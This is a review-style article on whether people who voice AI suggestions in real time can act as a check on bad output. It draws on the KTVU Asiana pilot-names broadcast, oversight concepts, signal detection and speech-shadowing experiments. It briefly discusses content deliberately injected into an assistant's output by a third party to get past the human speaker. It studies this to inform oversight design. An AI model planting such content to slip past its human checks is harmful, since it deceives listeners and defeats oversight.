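# Human review of AI output passed on in real time

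## Passing on AI output in real time, and what a review would require

Some artificial intelligence (AI) tools suggest words to a person during a conversation. A tool might supply a forgotten name through an earpiece or propose the next sentence on a call-centre screen, and the user has a few seconds to say it, change it or leave it out. Organisations commonly treat that user as the safeguard against bad output, since nothing reaches the listener unless a person says it. How well this safeguard works depends on the user's attention, memory and, above all, time. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people stop planted content in AI output while voicing it live. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as interpreting, reading aloud and searching for rare targets, and some comes from accidents.

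### The KTVU broadcast of July 2013

A well-documented case of this kind involved no AI. On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit a sea wall and crashed on a runway at San Francisco International Airport, killing three people and injuring more than 180. Six days later, during its noon newscast, the local television station KTVU showed what it said were the four pilots' names, and an anchor read them aloud. All four names were made up, and were recognisable as racist puns when spoken. The anchor told viewers that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, had confirmed the names, and that the station was still working out each pilot's role, according to the Los Angeles Times report *KTVU reportedly fires three producers for Asiana pilot name gaffe* (2013). The anchor was reading from a teleprompter, and the apology came after a commercial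 break, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *SF TV station fires 3 in connection with Asiana racist names scandal* (2013).

In its on-air apology, which ClickOnDetroit printed in *KTVU issues apology for on-air gaffe when naming Asiana flight 214 crew* (2013), KTVU said that nobody had sounded out the names, that the employee who then phoned the NTSB to confirm the spellings had not asked for the position of the person who answered, and that the station had then rushed the names to air. The NTSB said that a summer intern had confirmed the names without the authority to do so.

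All of these failures happened off air, at desks and on the telephone, where somebody could have taken half a minute to say the four names out loud. The newsroom could also have compared them with the names of the real pilot and copilot, whom Asiana had identified the Sunday before. The anchor was the last person able to keep the false names off the air, but had the least time to do it and could not look anything up in the middle of a bulletin. Unless the real names came to mind, the only clue was the sound of the false ones, and someone who first sees a name on a teleprompter may not notice how it sounds until saying it. The Asian American Journalists Association took a similar view, calling the anchor as much a victim as the viewers and the station's staff in a statement quoted in another Los Angeles Times report, *TV station, NTSB apologize in prank Asiana pilot names* (2013).

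One broadcast cannot show how often newsreaders fail in this way, because the errors they catch go unreported. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the anchor noticed something odd and carried on or noticed nothing, which matters because the two failures call for different remedies.

### Relays and reviewers

A live assist is an AI tool that supplies words or advice while its user is in a conversation or broadcast and must respond within seconds. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built one, *LlamaPIE*, that listens through a headset and whispers one to three words when it predicts that the wearer needs them. *Understood* (2025) describes a mixed-reality system for adults with ADHD that requests new word suggestions every second while the user talks and keeps refreshing the suggestion panel while the user looks at it.

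People also turn other tools into live assists without anyone planning it. The speech agent in *Jarvis* (2026) takes part in meetings, and in some sessions it showed its pending answer on a screen before speaking. Occasionally a participant read the answer aloud first, so the agent only confirmed what the participant had said. To anyone not watching the screen, this would have sounded like two sources agreeing, though both answers came from the agent.

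A relay is a person who passes on AI output that would not otherwise reach its audience, without judging it first. A reviewer judges the output against some independent standard and can stop or change it before it takes effect. The terms describe what a person does with a given piece of output, so a call-centre agent may relay one suggestion and review the next.

Baum and Laux (2026) draw a related distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which aims to clarify the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". On their account, a human in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process can't produce output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning the process produces output by default, but the person stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override the result. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.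 If a computer acts only once somebody approves, the approver is a gate. If it acts unless somebody objects within ten seconds, the person who can object is a switch, even though both people may press similar buttons.

Somebody who repeats an earpiece's words to a customer is a gate in this sense. This has an advantage over a veto window, where an inattentive person lets everything through, because a speaker in doubt can stop the output by staying silent. But the other party notices silence in a live conversation, and the speaker is there to talk. A speaker who repeats the words out of habit protects nobody. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, draw the same conclusion from the distinction, writing that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

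Gates differ from relays, though. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who uses a risk score when deciding on parole. No decision happens without the judge, who reasons from the law and the facts of the case and may set the score aside. A person can be necessary to a decision with or without exercising judgment. One person can hold both roles, and sometimes nobody else is available, but Baum and Laux warn that such a person works as a part of the process being checked. They see a danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

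They also ask whether the person's judgment could exist without the machine. In what they call complementary arrangements, the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means; in hybrid ones, the person thinks through the system's representations. This matters for live assists, which are most useful where the user has no independent view. Chen and colleagues asked 15 people to read a passage and then answer interview questions about it. Accuracy was 37% without the assistant and 87% with it. The benefit was large, but on most questions the participants had no correct answer of their own to check a whisper against, so many of them would have been poorly placed to notice a wrong one.

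*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight must be a deliberate activity to which somebody has explicitly assigned people. It also distinguishes those who carry out a task with an AI system from those who oversee the task. A speaker who happens to spot a mistake has done something useful, but that doesn't make them an overseer. Kevin Baum co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is closer to one school's position than to three independent findings. The definitions should be judged by how well they classify real cases, and they classify the earpiece and the parole judge sensibly.

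### Kinds of anomalous content

Anomalous content is output that is false, out of place or not what the task calls for, whatever its cause. Different kinds require very different things of a speaker, as a call to an electricity supplier can illustrate.

If the tool proposes a sentence with its words scrambled, the output is garbled, and the agent can see this just by attending to the words. If it proposes a well-formed sentence about refunds for cancelled flights on a call about something else, the output is out of context, and the agent must keep the subject of the call in mind to catch it. If it gives the customer's exit fee as £50 when the fee is £75, the output is plausible but false. The agent can't detect the error from the sentence or the conversation, so they must know the fee or look it up. If the tool lists every saving that a new tariff offers but omits that the contract runs for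 two years, the output is slanted even though each statement is true. To catch that, the agent must know what is missing and have some view of what the customer ought to be told.

A check that works well on garbled text may therefore be useless against a wrong fee, and a single figure for "errors caught" doesn't show the difference. The KTVU names were errors of both kinds. They were false but plausible on paper, at least to a hurried reader, and obviously out of place when spoken aloud.

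Injected content is anomalous content that a third party, or the tool's own operator, has put into the output on purpose. It can take any of the forms above, but somebody has chosen the form, and a person who wants words to get past a speaker has no reason to choose scrambled ones. Many accidental errors are easy to see, so catch rates for them probably overstate a speaker's chances of catching injected content. Experimenters use something similar but milder, the planted error, which is a mistake they insert to count how often people catch it.

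### What a catch requires

For a speaker to stop an anomaly, three things have to happen in order:

P(stopped) = P(noticed) × P(judged wrong, if noticed) × P(stopped in time, if judged wrong)

The probabilities multiply because each one after the first applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. A speaker who notices 80% of anomalies, correctly judges 80% of those to be wrong and stops 80% of those in time will stop 51% overall. Strength in one step can't make up for weakness in another, so a speaker who notices only 30% of the anomalies will stop at most 30% of them, even with perfect judgment and reflexes. The formula counts only deliberate catches, so it excludes false sentences that a speaker skips by luck after losing their place.

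Gaube and colleagues list similar conditions for error detection in general: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work. Because the success rates for the steps are multiplied, the rate for any one step is only an upper limit for the whole. Many experiments measure whether participants report an error, which covers noticing and judging but not whether they could have stopped themselves from saying it aloud.

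People can notice an error in AI output and still fail to act on it, even without time pressure. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with wrong ones that were at least two points off on a five-point scale, and 26 of these were usable. They told the raters to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but did not mention the planted errors. They separately measured how far the raters agreed with each AI score and whether the raters moved their own scores towards the planted ones.

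The experts' agreement ratings distinguished planted scores from sound ones moderately well. For a pair with one of each, the ratings put them in the right order 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings of bad and good output still overlapped a good deal, even though the experts had already watched the video and formed their own opinions, which a live speaker would not have done.

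### The time available

Lag is the time between receiving a word and saying it. Conversational speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, so someone who repeats words from an earpiece with a one-second lag is about 2.5 words behind. With a quarter-second lag, they are about 0.6 of a word behind. A word at this speed lasts 0.4 seconds on average, so the speaker will often begin saying a word before hearing all of it.

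The speaker has to notice a problem, judge it and stop within that interval, or else notice and judge while still talking. Where the problem appears in the sentence also matters. If the last word of a 30-word sentence makes it false, a speaker with a one-second lag has already said 27 words when that word arrives. The speaker can withhold the ending, but the listener has heard nearly all of the claim and may well fill in the rest.

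Reading the whole suggestion before speaking lengthens the delay between seeing each word and saying it. *Return-sweep saccades in oral reading* gives a silent reading speed of about 250 words a minute, so 30 words take 7.2 seconds to read, and they take another 12 to say. The delay is then 7.2 seconds for the first word and 12 for the last, compared with one second for a person repeating by ear. More important, the reader has seen the whole sentence before starting to say it.

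Reading such a passage before speaking leaves seven seconds of silence, which is long on a telephone call. A speaker can read while the other party talks, but has to listen at the same time. A display that refreshes every second, like the one in *Understood*, could also change several times in those seven seconds if it showed passages of that length. Very short prompts avoid the problem. The whispers in Chen and colleagues' training dialogues last about 0.7 seconds, so a wearer can hear one to the end before saying it. With whispers that short, the wearer's knowledge is more likely than time to limit the review.

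A newsreader with an unseen script falls in between. The text is on the screen, but people reading aloud keep their eyes only slightly ahead of their voice, even though at the speeds above their eyes could reach the end of a 30-word sentence while the voice was on word 18. Laubrock and Kliegl (2015), in *The eye-voice span during reading aloud*, recorded the eyes and voices of 32 young adults who read 144 German sentences aloud. On average, a reader's eyes landed on a word 561 milliseconds before the voice began it, and ran about 16 letters ahead. When the lead grew too large, readers looked longer at a word or moved their eyes back. Laubrock and Kliegl attributed this to the limited number of words a person can hold in memory while waiting to say them.

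So an anchor who first saw the four names on the teleprompter would have had about half a second with each before saying it. The volunteers were not broadcasters, and practice may help. But studies of pianists and typists reviewed by Laubrock and Kliegl suggest that the benefit is limited. Experts take in more notes or letters ahead of their hands, but the lead stays at about one second. Rehearsing the script before the programme would have helped far more.

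### Detection rates, false alarms and rare errors

The detection rate is the share of anomalies that a person notices. Somebody who objected to every suggestion would score 100%, so the detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, which are cases where a person stops or changes sound output. A third quantity, the base rate, is the share of all output that is anomalous.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, ties the first two together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell bad output from good, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before calling something bad. If H is the share of anomalies a person flags, F the share of sound output the person flags,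 and z the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, then:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Some invented but plausible numbers show why it matters to separate sensitivity from criterion. Suppose a speaker flags 70% of anomalies and 5% of sound suggestions. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.17 and a fairly strict criterion (c) of 0.56. In a run of 1,000 suggestions with a base rate of 1%, the speaker catches 7 of the 10 anomalies and wrongly stops about 50 sound suggestions. If the same speaker relaxes the criterion to zero with no change in sensitivity, the detection rate rises to 86% and the false alarm rate to 14%. The speaker then catches one or two more anomalies but wrongly stops nearly 90 more sound suggestions.

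Each of those false alarms makes the speaker hesitate or drop a sentence in front of a listener. Because the tool is seldom wrong, a speaker who lets most things pass may be making a reasonable trade-off rather than being careless. An employer who wants speakers to catch more errors has to accept more interruptions or find a way to help them tell errors from correct output more reliably.

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing one from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that researchers consistently trace this rise mainly to a stricter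 criterion, meaning that people still see about as well but want more evidence before they say yes. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. If the effect carries over to live assists, users of a more accurate tool would be less likely to catch each remaining error.

It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to live conversation. Visual search is a different task from talking, and Caruso and colleagues point to studies, including one on spotting road hazards, in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after answering whether they had been right. A speaker on a live call may seldom find out which suggestions were wrong. Still, the pattern also appears outside medical scans and luggage screening. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled examples for AI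 systems missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Pooling more people's judgments did not reduce the miss rate, as one would expect when most individuals miss the target and the majority decides.

The form of the AI's help can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares tools that recommend an answer with tools that help the user weigh hypotheses. Recommendations changed how much evidence users considered sufficient, while help with weighing hypotheses left that threshold close to its level without AI. A live assist usually gives its user a recommendation, worded as a sentence ready to say.

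## Repeating speech as it is heard

The quickest way to pass on a sentence heard through an earpiece is to start repeating it before it ends. Psychologists call this shadowing, and have used it since at least the early 1950s to study attention and word recognition. Most of their volunteers repeated recordings of ordinary speech, and few of the researchers were studying whether people would refuse to say something. But the task is much like repeating an AI assistant's words from an earpiece, and some of the recordings contained words that did not belong there.

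### How closely people can follow

In a typical experiment, a volunteer wears headphones and tries to repeat a recording with as little delay as possible. Marslen-Wilson (1973) pointed out in *Linguistic Structure and Speech Shadowing at Very Short Latencies* that people start to repeat a sentence before they have heard all of it. This lets the experimenter time the response to each word.

For words of one or two syllables in normal sentences, the typical lag is 250 to 275 milliseconds from the start of the word. Marslen-Wilson (1987), in *Functional parallelism in spoken word-recognition*, took this figure from shadowing experiments and from a related task in which people respond as soon as they hear a particular word. Marslen-Wilson allows 50 to 75 milliseconds for producing the response, which leaves about 200 milliseconds for recognising the word.

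The words in such experiments lasted 375 to 420 milliseconds on average, according to Marslen-Wilson's *Perceiving Speech and Perceiving Words*. A close shadower therefore starts to say a word 100 to 170 milliseconds before hearing the end of it. A user of a live assist could stay further behind, but would then have to hold more words in memory while listening to the next ones.

### Recognising a word before it ends

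A listener hears roughly two speech sounds in 200 milliseconds. On average, more than 40 words in a 20,000-word dictionary of American English still fit those sounds, so the listener also needs context to identify the word by then. Marslen-Wilson cites a 1980 study by Grosjean, who played listeners longer and longer fragments of a word and asked them to identify it. They needed an average of 199 milliseconds when the word came in a sentence, and 333 when they heard the same recording of the word alone.

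Marslen-Wilson and Welsh explained this with what became known as the cohort model. On hearing the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of a word, the listener unconsciously calls up every word they know that begins that way. As more sound arrives, words drop out if they no longer match it, would make no sense in the sentence or would break its grammar. The listener recognises the word when only one candidate remains. In isolation, "trespass" becomes certain only at the "p", which separates it from "tress" and "trestle". In a sentence that rules out the other two, a listener may recognise it by the first "s". Expectation alone cannot identify a word in this model, because only sound can make a word a candidate.

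The 1987 version gives context a smaller role. Listeners find the word that best matches the sound, and use context only when they fit the word's meaning and grammar into the sentence. This version better explains how people can hear an unlikely word correctly. If context could rule out candidates, an out-of-place word would be among the first ruled out.

Some psychologists doubted that these tasks measured recognition. Forster argued in 1981 that people who respond before the end of a word must in some way be guessing, from fragments of sound and knowledge of the context. Marslen-Wilson replied that no more natural task had shown that recognition happens later, and that calling the early responses guesses assumed the point in dispute.

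Which account is right makes little difference to anyone who relies on a speaker to check AI output. In both, the speaker's sense of what is likely helps determine what they say, and much of that sense comes from the preceding words. In a live assist, the tool has supplied those words too, so half a sentence that leads up to a wrong word makes that word easier to accept.

Marslen-Wilson accepts that listeners often recognise short, uncommon words and grammatical words such as "of" and "the" late, and that they sometimes identify a word only after hearing the next one. This could matter for "not", which is short and grammatical but reverses the meaning of a sentence. A close shadower may have to say it or leave it out before being sure whether the speaker said it.

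### Repairing damaged words

In Marslen-Wilson's 1975 study, *Sentence perception as an interactive parallel process*, people shadowed sentences in which some words began normally but then had a wrong syllable. The shadowers often restored the original word, and they were more likely to do so when it suited the meaning and grammar of the sentence.

Marslen-Wilson and Welsh followed this up in 1978, in *Processing interactions and lexical access during word-recognition in continuous speech*, using passages with mispronounced words, such as "travedy" for "tragedy". Shadowers again often said the correct word, in many cases without a pause. These fluent restorations were more common when the wrong sound was close to the right one, when it came late in the word and when the context made the word predictable.

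The lags help to explain why errors late in a word are easier to repair. If the last syllable of "tomorrow" is wrong, a shadower who is a quarter of a second behind has probably recognised the word and started saying it before that syllable arrives. To repeat the error, the shadower would have to change the word partway through. An error in the first syllable brings the wrong candidate words to mind from the start, and the shadower has not started saying the correct one.

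Shadowers plainly understand what they are saying as they say it, since context could not otherwise affect their repairs. This is encouraging for oversight, because nobody can notice an out-of-place sentence without understanding it. But shadowers use this understanding to keep the speech going, so they repair anomalies that could have served as warnings, sometimes before they have had any chance to think about them.

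People quickly notice damaged words when that is their only task. In another set of experiments, Marslen-Wilson played listeners real and invented words and asked them to tell the two apart. "Trenker", for example, stops being a possible English word at the "k". Listeners rejected an invented word about 450 milliseconds after the last sound that could still have belonged to a real one. The delay was the same whether the invented word went wrong at its second sound or its fifth, and whether it had one syllable or three.

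Comparing the 450-millisecond figure with the shadowing lags suggests how much a speaker could gain by waiting longer before repeating each word. A speaker with a quarter-second lag would reach the bad sound about 0.2 seconds before deciding that anything was wrong. A speaker with a one-second lag would decide about half a second before reaching it, which leaves some time to stop. The comparison is rough, partly because the 450 milliseconds include the time taken to respond. The listeners also heard isolated items and did not have to speak, so a person in conversation would probably be slower. The test covered only garbled words, not plausible but false sentences.

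### Whether a silent repair counts as a catch

Suppose an electricity supplier's AI tool whispers to an agent that a contract "rums for two years", and the agent says "runs", so the customer hears a correct sentence. If a person is on the call to keep bad output from the customer, the agent has done that.

A fluent restoration is still hard to call a catch. The previous section split a catch into noticing the problem, judging it to be wrong and stopping it in time, and a restoration can happen without the first two. Unlike a copy editor who silently corrects a misprint, a shadower who was never aware of the distorted word can't say afterwards what was wrong or why they changed it. They also can't take the word as a sign that the tool has developed a fault and that its next sentence needs more care.

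Researchers who count catches in different ways could therefore get very different results. Suppose a tool produced 100 garbled words, and a speaker silently repaired 40, stopped to report 10, and repeated the other 50. An experimenter who counted the errors that reached the listener would find that the speaker had blocked half of the garbled words. One who counted reports would put the detection rate at 10%. Both would be right, but an employer who wanted to know whether staff would report a failing tool would need the second number.

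Some shadowers who corrected a mistake without pausing may still have noticed it, known what the speaker meant and seen no reason to stop, as people often do in ordinary conversation. But they were repeating the speech so quickly that they probably had little time to deliberate, and even a conscious correction is of little use to anyone else if the shadower doesn't report it.

Repairs also replace words only with ones the speaker expects. This helps when the expected word is right, but it could introduce an error when a tool correctly gives an unusual surname or an unfamiliar tariff. It also does not catch an exit fee of £50 that should be £75, since "fifty" fits the sentence as well as "seventy-five" does. Repair is therefore most useful against accidental garbling, which is also the kind of error a listener could most easily have spotted unaided.

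### When one message turns into another

If the tool damages one word, the rest of the sentence is still intact. Switching to a different topic mid-sentence would be a more serious fault, and some early research on attention came close to testing this kind of switch.

In 1953 Colin Cherry had people shadow a passage in one ear and ignore another passage in the other. They repeated the first quite accurately but mostly missed changes in the second, such as a switch from English to German or from one man's voice to another's. The strength of the effect is hard to judge because Cherry reported no actual data, as Vitevitch noted in *Change Deafness* (2003). If the effect holds for live assists, an agent who repeats a whisper in one ear may miss what a caller says in the other, including words that would have shown the whisper was wrong.

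Treisman (1960), in *Contextual cues in selective listening*, played a different passage to each ear and asked people to repeat what they heard in one ear. Partway through, the passages switched ears. The instructions required people to stay with the same ear, even though the passage they had been repeating now continued in the other. At the switch, people occasionally said one or two words from the wrong ear, and they did so more often when the passage made its next words easier to predict.

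The shadowers never followed the meaning from one ear to the other for more than a word or two. Treisman used this result to question Donald Broadbent's 1958 idea that attention works as a filter that keeps out the rejected message. One possible explanation was that the filter only makes rejected speech harder to notice, so some of it still gets through.

The shadowers' next response matters more for a live assist. The ear they were listening to had switched from one passage to another, so the new words were clearly out of context. They stumbled at most briefly and then repeated the new passage. Their words can't show whether they noticed the change. Many may have found it obvious and carried on because the experimenter had told them to repeat that ear. The same doubt applies to the KTVU anchor, since a person whose job is to say what comes through the earpiece has a reason to keep going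 even after noticing that something is wrong.

### Missing a change of voice

Vitevitch asked shadowers what they had noticed. In the first of three experiments, 24 students each repeated 100 single words as quickly and accurately as they could, with a one-minute break after the 50th word. Half of the students heard the same man throughout, and the other half heard a different man after the break. At the end, they all answered three increasingly direct questions, the last of which was whether the voice had been the same in both halves.

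Of the 12 students who had heard two voices, 5 failed to report the change even then. All 12 who had heard a single voice correctly said so.

The first voice might have faded from memory during the minute of silence, so Vitevitch repeated the experiment with 14 new students and no break, and 8 of them missed the change. In a third experiment, 20 other people heard the same word twice and judged whether one man had said it or two. They recognised different voices as different at least 90% of the time, so the two men did not simply sound alike.

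Together, the two shadowing experiments give 13 misses out of 26. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but even 30% is high for a change that most people hear easily when they listen for it. The students were not especially short of time, either. They responded 0.8 to 1 second after the start of a word, several times the lag of a close shadower in connected speech, and the next word came a second after each response.

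Half of the words were easy to recognise, because they were common and had few similar-sounding neighbours, and the rest were hard. After the change of voice in the first experiment, students who had missed it responded 52 milliseconds faster to easy words than to hard ones, while those who had noticed it were only 13 milliseconds faster. In the second experiment, the differences were 36 and 14 milliseconds. Those who missed the change also responded faster to easy words than they had before it. Vitevitch concluded from the response times that these students had kept their attention on the words and so became more efficient at repeating them, whereas the others had given some attention to the voice.

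If so, people who are more skilled at relaying speech might notice somewhat less of what they hear. An employer who judges agents by how smoothly they deliver suggestions might then reward those who notice less. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, though, because the groups had five to eight members each and the students who noticed the new voice were not significantly slower overall than those who had heard only one voice.

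The findings apply only partly to live assists. The students repeated unrelated words, so they had no overall meaning to follow that an anomaly could disrupt. Shadowers can also safely ignore a voice but not the sense of a sentence, so many who missed a new speaker might well have stopped at an absurd statement. A third party who took over a tool's output would probably keep its synthetic voice, so the person repeating the output could notice the takeover only from the content.

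People overlook a new voice in conversation too. Kimberly Fenn and colleagues interviewed volunteers by telephone, supposedly about their memories of smells, and had another woman take over after the third of twelve questions. Jarrett (2011) reports in *Change deafness* that only 1 of 16 people noticed in the first experiment and 1 of 24 in the second, even when the researchers asked directly about a change of voice. Most could still tell either interviewer's voice from a stranger's afterwards, so they had retained something of both voices. When a man replaced the woman, 11 of 12 people noticed.

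In another experiment, the researchers told people beforehand that the voice might change, and nine out of 12 reported the change. A warning may only make people more willing to report a change, but six of the nine also knew exactly when it happened, so at least half of the group had heard it.

This is the most hopeful result in this line of research. Listeners who were told what to listen for usually noticed the change, while unwarned listeners on the same kind of call almost never did. But the volunteers were talking on the telephone, not shadowing, and the warning named one specific event that would happen soon if it happened at all. Employers can seldom give such a precise warning. "The assistant may be wrong" covers every kind of anomalous content, and an agent would have to keep it in mind through a whole shift in which nearly all the suggestions were sound.

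### People who speak for somebody else

Researchers have also used shadowing in experiments with real conversation. In November 1977 the social psychologist Stanley Milgram began using a radio link to feed words to a person who repeated them to somebody else. Milgram called the combination a cyranoid, after Cyrano de Bergerac, the poet in Edmond Rostand's play who gives a handsome but tongue-tied nobleman the words to woo with.

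*Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) reconstructs this work from papers at Yale University, since Milgram never published most of it. The technique needed little training. In demonstrations that Milgram filmed in 1981, some participants first talked to a cyranoid without knowing it, then practised shadowing for a few minutes and played the part themselves with a stranger. In an earlier film, Milgram and several assistants took turns supplying the words, switching every few minutes. The woman talking to the cyranoid still appeared to believe that she was talking to one person with thoughts of their own.

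In a 1983 letter, Milgram compared cyranoids to his obedience experiments, except that one person tells another what to say rather than what to do. The comparison is useful for live assists, where a worker may say a doubtful sentence aloud because they are expected to, whatever they think of it.

Corti later replaced the human source with a chatbot. In *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015), trained shadowers held ten-minute conversations using only the replies of Cleverbot, a chatbot that drew on its past exchanges with people on the internet. Corti and Gillespie called this combination of a human speaker and a computer's words an echoborg. In the first study, a researcher read Cleverbot's replies into a microphone, and a shadower in another room repeated them to the participant. Both spoke every reply, but neither had the task of judging it.

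Cleverbot conversed poorly by present standards. Chatbots of that period lost track of the conversation, failed to clear up misunderstandings and responded mainly to the last thing typed, so the shadowers must have said many things that were out of place. The researchers also replaced Cleverbot's answers to certain questions with fixed ones. When asked for a name, the shadower said "My name is Kim", whatever their own name was. The rules required the shadowers to say what they received and nothing else, so none of this was a failure of review.

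In the first study, 41 participants questioned a chatbot and a human at the same time and then said which was which. All 21 who received typed replies chose correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard shadowers speak the replies, which is not a significant difference. But the human voice raised the chatbot's average rating for how human it seemed from 2.1 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale. It did not change the human's rating, which was already above 8.

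In the second study, participants had to decide whether the other party was passing on a chatbot's words or was a person pretending to be a chatbot. Those who met a shadower in person were more likely than those who read the replies on a screen to think the other party was pretending. In the third study, participants did not know a chatbot was involved. Most of those who spoke to a shadower sensed nothing robotic about the conversation, unlike those who read text.

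These results suggest that relaying AI output through a person may make the audience less suspicious of errors, a harm that the speaker's detection rate does not measure. Strange replies on a screen can alert a reader that a machine may have written them. When a person says the same words, the listener may look for a human explanation or not find them strange at all. A speaker who blocks few errors could therefore leave the audience worse protected than if it had used the tool directly, because the audience would have been suspicious enough to catch some errors itself. In the first study, however, the human voice fooled hardly anyone when participants knew that one of the two was a chatbot and had a human to compare it with, so telling callers about the tool might preserve some of their caution.

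Corti and Gillespie describe shadowing as undemanding enough that a practised speaker can do other things at the same time, such as shaking their head when they find themselves saying "no". A speaker who can match a gesture to a word has understood the word in time to act on it, which fits the restoration experiments. But being able to gesture along with speech is weak evidence that a speaker can check it, because checking requires them to stand back from what they are saying and compare it with something else.

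Milgram's research questions from 1977 include how aware shadowers are of what they repeat, and what would happen to someone who shadowed for days, weeks or months. Corti's thesis includes a chapter of reflections by researchers who tried the method themselves. These first-hand accounts can describe what it is like to speak another person's words, but measuring a detection rate requires planting errors and counting how many the speaker stops.

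In 1979 Milgram also proposed studying what happens when shadowers can add their own thoughts and need not repeat everything they hear. This would have been closer to a modern live assist than any of the experiments with strict repetition, since a speaker who may depart from the words is at least free to reject them. The proposal was part of a grant application to the US National Science Foundation, which turned down both the original and a revised version. The foundation's reviewers thought that Milgram had found a clever technique and was looking for a use for it.

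## Understanding and checking while speaking

To review a suggested sentence, an agent on a live call has to compare it with something else, such as what the caller said a minute ago or the price list, while listening and talking. Psychologists use dual-task experiments to study how much mental capacity speech leaves for other work. People do two things at once, and researchers measure how much worse they do at each.

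### Choosing one response at a time

People can often look, listen and move at the same time without difficulty, but they have trouble when two tasks each require a decision. The psychologist Harold Pashler explained this by dividing a task into three stages: perceiving a signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. The first and last stages can overlap with the stages of another task, but a person selects only one response at a time, so the next selection has to wait. Psychologists call this limit the central bottleneck.

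Simple arithmetic gives the length of the wait. Let P1 and P2 be the times a person needs to perceive the two signals, S1 the time needed to select the first response, and G the gap between the signals. Then:

wait = (P1 + S1) − (G + P2), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose each signal takes 100 milliseconds to perceive and the first response takes 200 milliseconds to select. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, its response has to wait 150 milliseconds. If it comes 300 milliseconds after, there is no wait because the bottleneck is already free.

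In 2002 Ferreira and Pashler tested whether speaking is subject to the same limit by having people name pictures while telling sounds apart. Declerck and Kormos (2012) explain in *The effect of dual task demands and proficiency on second language speech* that the tasks interfered at the stages where speakers retrieve a word and its overall sound form, but not at the later, more automatic stage of selecting individual speech sounds.

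Deciding whether to let a sentence through is also a choice, so it should compete with finding words for the bottleneck. If finding each word occupied the bottleneck for 200 of the 400 milliseconds the word lasts, half the time would remain for everything else. A judgment that needs one second of undivided thought would then take two seconds, during which the speaker would say five more words.

These invented figures may be too pessimistic for people who repeat ready-made words. Someone naming a picture has to find the word, while someone repeating a whisper is given it and has less to choose. Strict repetition may therefore leave more attention for checking than ordinary conversation does. A user who rewords suggestions, or keeps deciding whether to use them, loses some of that advantage.

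### Remembering words while speaking

Checking also needs memory, because a speaker can't compare a sentence with one they have forgotten. In Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that holds and handles information for a short time, a component called the phonological loop stores the sounds of words. Christoffels (2004) writes in *Cognitive studies in simultaneous interpreting* that a sound fades from the loop in about two seconds unless the person silently repeats the word. Two seconds is about five words of conversation. Talking aloud interferes with silent repetition, so people who keep saying "the, the, the" while hearing a list of words remember fewer of them.

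Other people's speech enters verbal short-term memory whether or not the listener wants it to, and similar-sounding words are harder to remember than dissimilar ones. An agent trying to remember "fifteen pounds" while both they and a caller are talking will therefore have trouble noticing when the tool quietly plays "fifty".

Christoffels tested whether speaking also disrupts memory for stories, which are more coherent than lists. Thirty Dutch students listened to short stories of about 85 words, half of which had their sentences scrambled. While listening and for 20 seconds after each story ended, the students either kept silent, repeated a meaningless "de, de, de" or repeated the Dutch words for "dog, cat, mouse". They then wrote down as much of the story as they could, word for word.

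| What the listener was saying | Recall of normal stories | Recall of scrambled stories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 49% |
| "De, de, de" | 57% | 46% |
| "Dog, cat, mouse" (in Dutch) | 49% | 44% |

The differences between the speaking conditions were all statistically significant for normal stories, but none were for scrambled stories. Silent listeners scored 15 percentage points higher on normal stories than on scrambled ones. Those repeating real words scored only 5 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Speaking seems mainly to have taken away the benefit of the story's structure. This is worrying for oversight because a listener recognises an out-of-context sentence by how badly it fits with what came before.

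Christoffels suggested that speaking may keep people from turning sounds into a connected account before the sounds fade. If so, comprehension should suffer as well as memory, but the experiment did not measure comprehension. Repeating three different words may also simply take more effort than repeating one syllable. The students' task may have been harder than a relay's in one respect, because "dog, cat, mouse" has nothing to do with the story, whereas a relay repeats the words they hear.

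Some people seem to cope better than others. The same students, none of whom had interpreted before, then tried to interpret a four-minute English text into Dutch. Those who had remembered more while saying "dog, cat, mouse" tended to interpret better. The correlation was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in their interpreting scores. Christoffels also cites work by Padilla, Bajo and colleagues in which professional interpreters, unlike students and other people, remembered as much while speaking as while silent. Either training had taught them to do this or people who could already do it had become interpreters.

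### Recall after listening, shadowing and interpreting

Using a live assist is more like repeating or translating a text than like reciting the names of animals. Christoffels lists several experiments, the earliest by David Gerver in 1974, in which people remembered less of a text after interpreting it simultaneously than after only listening to it.

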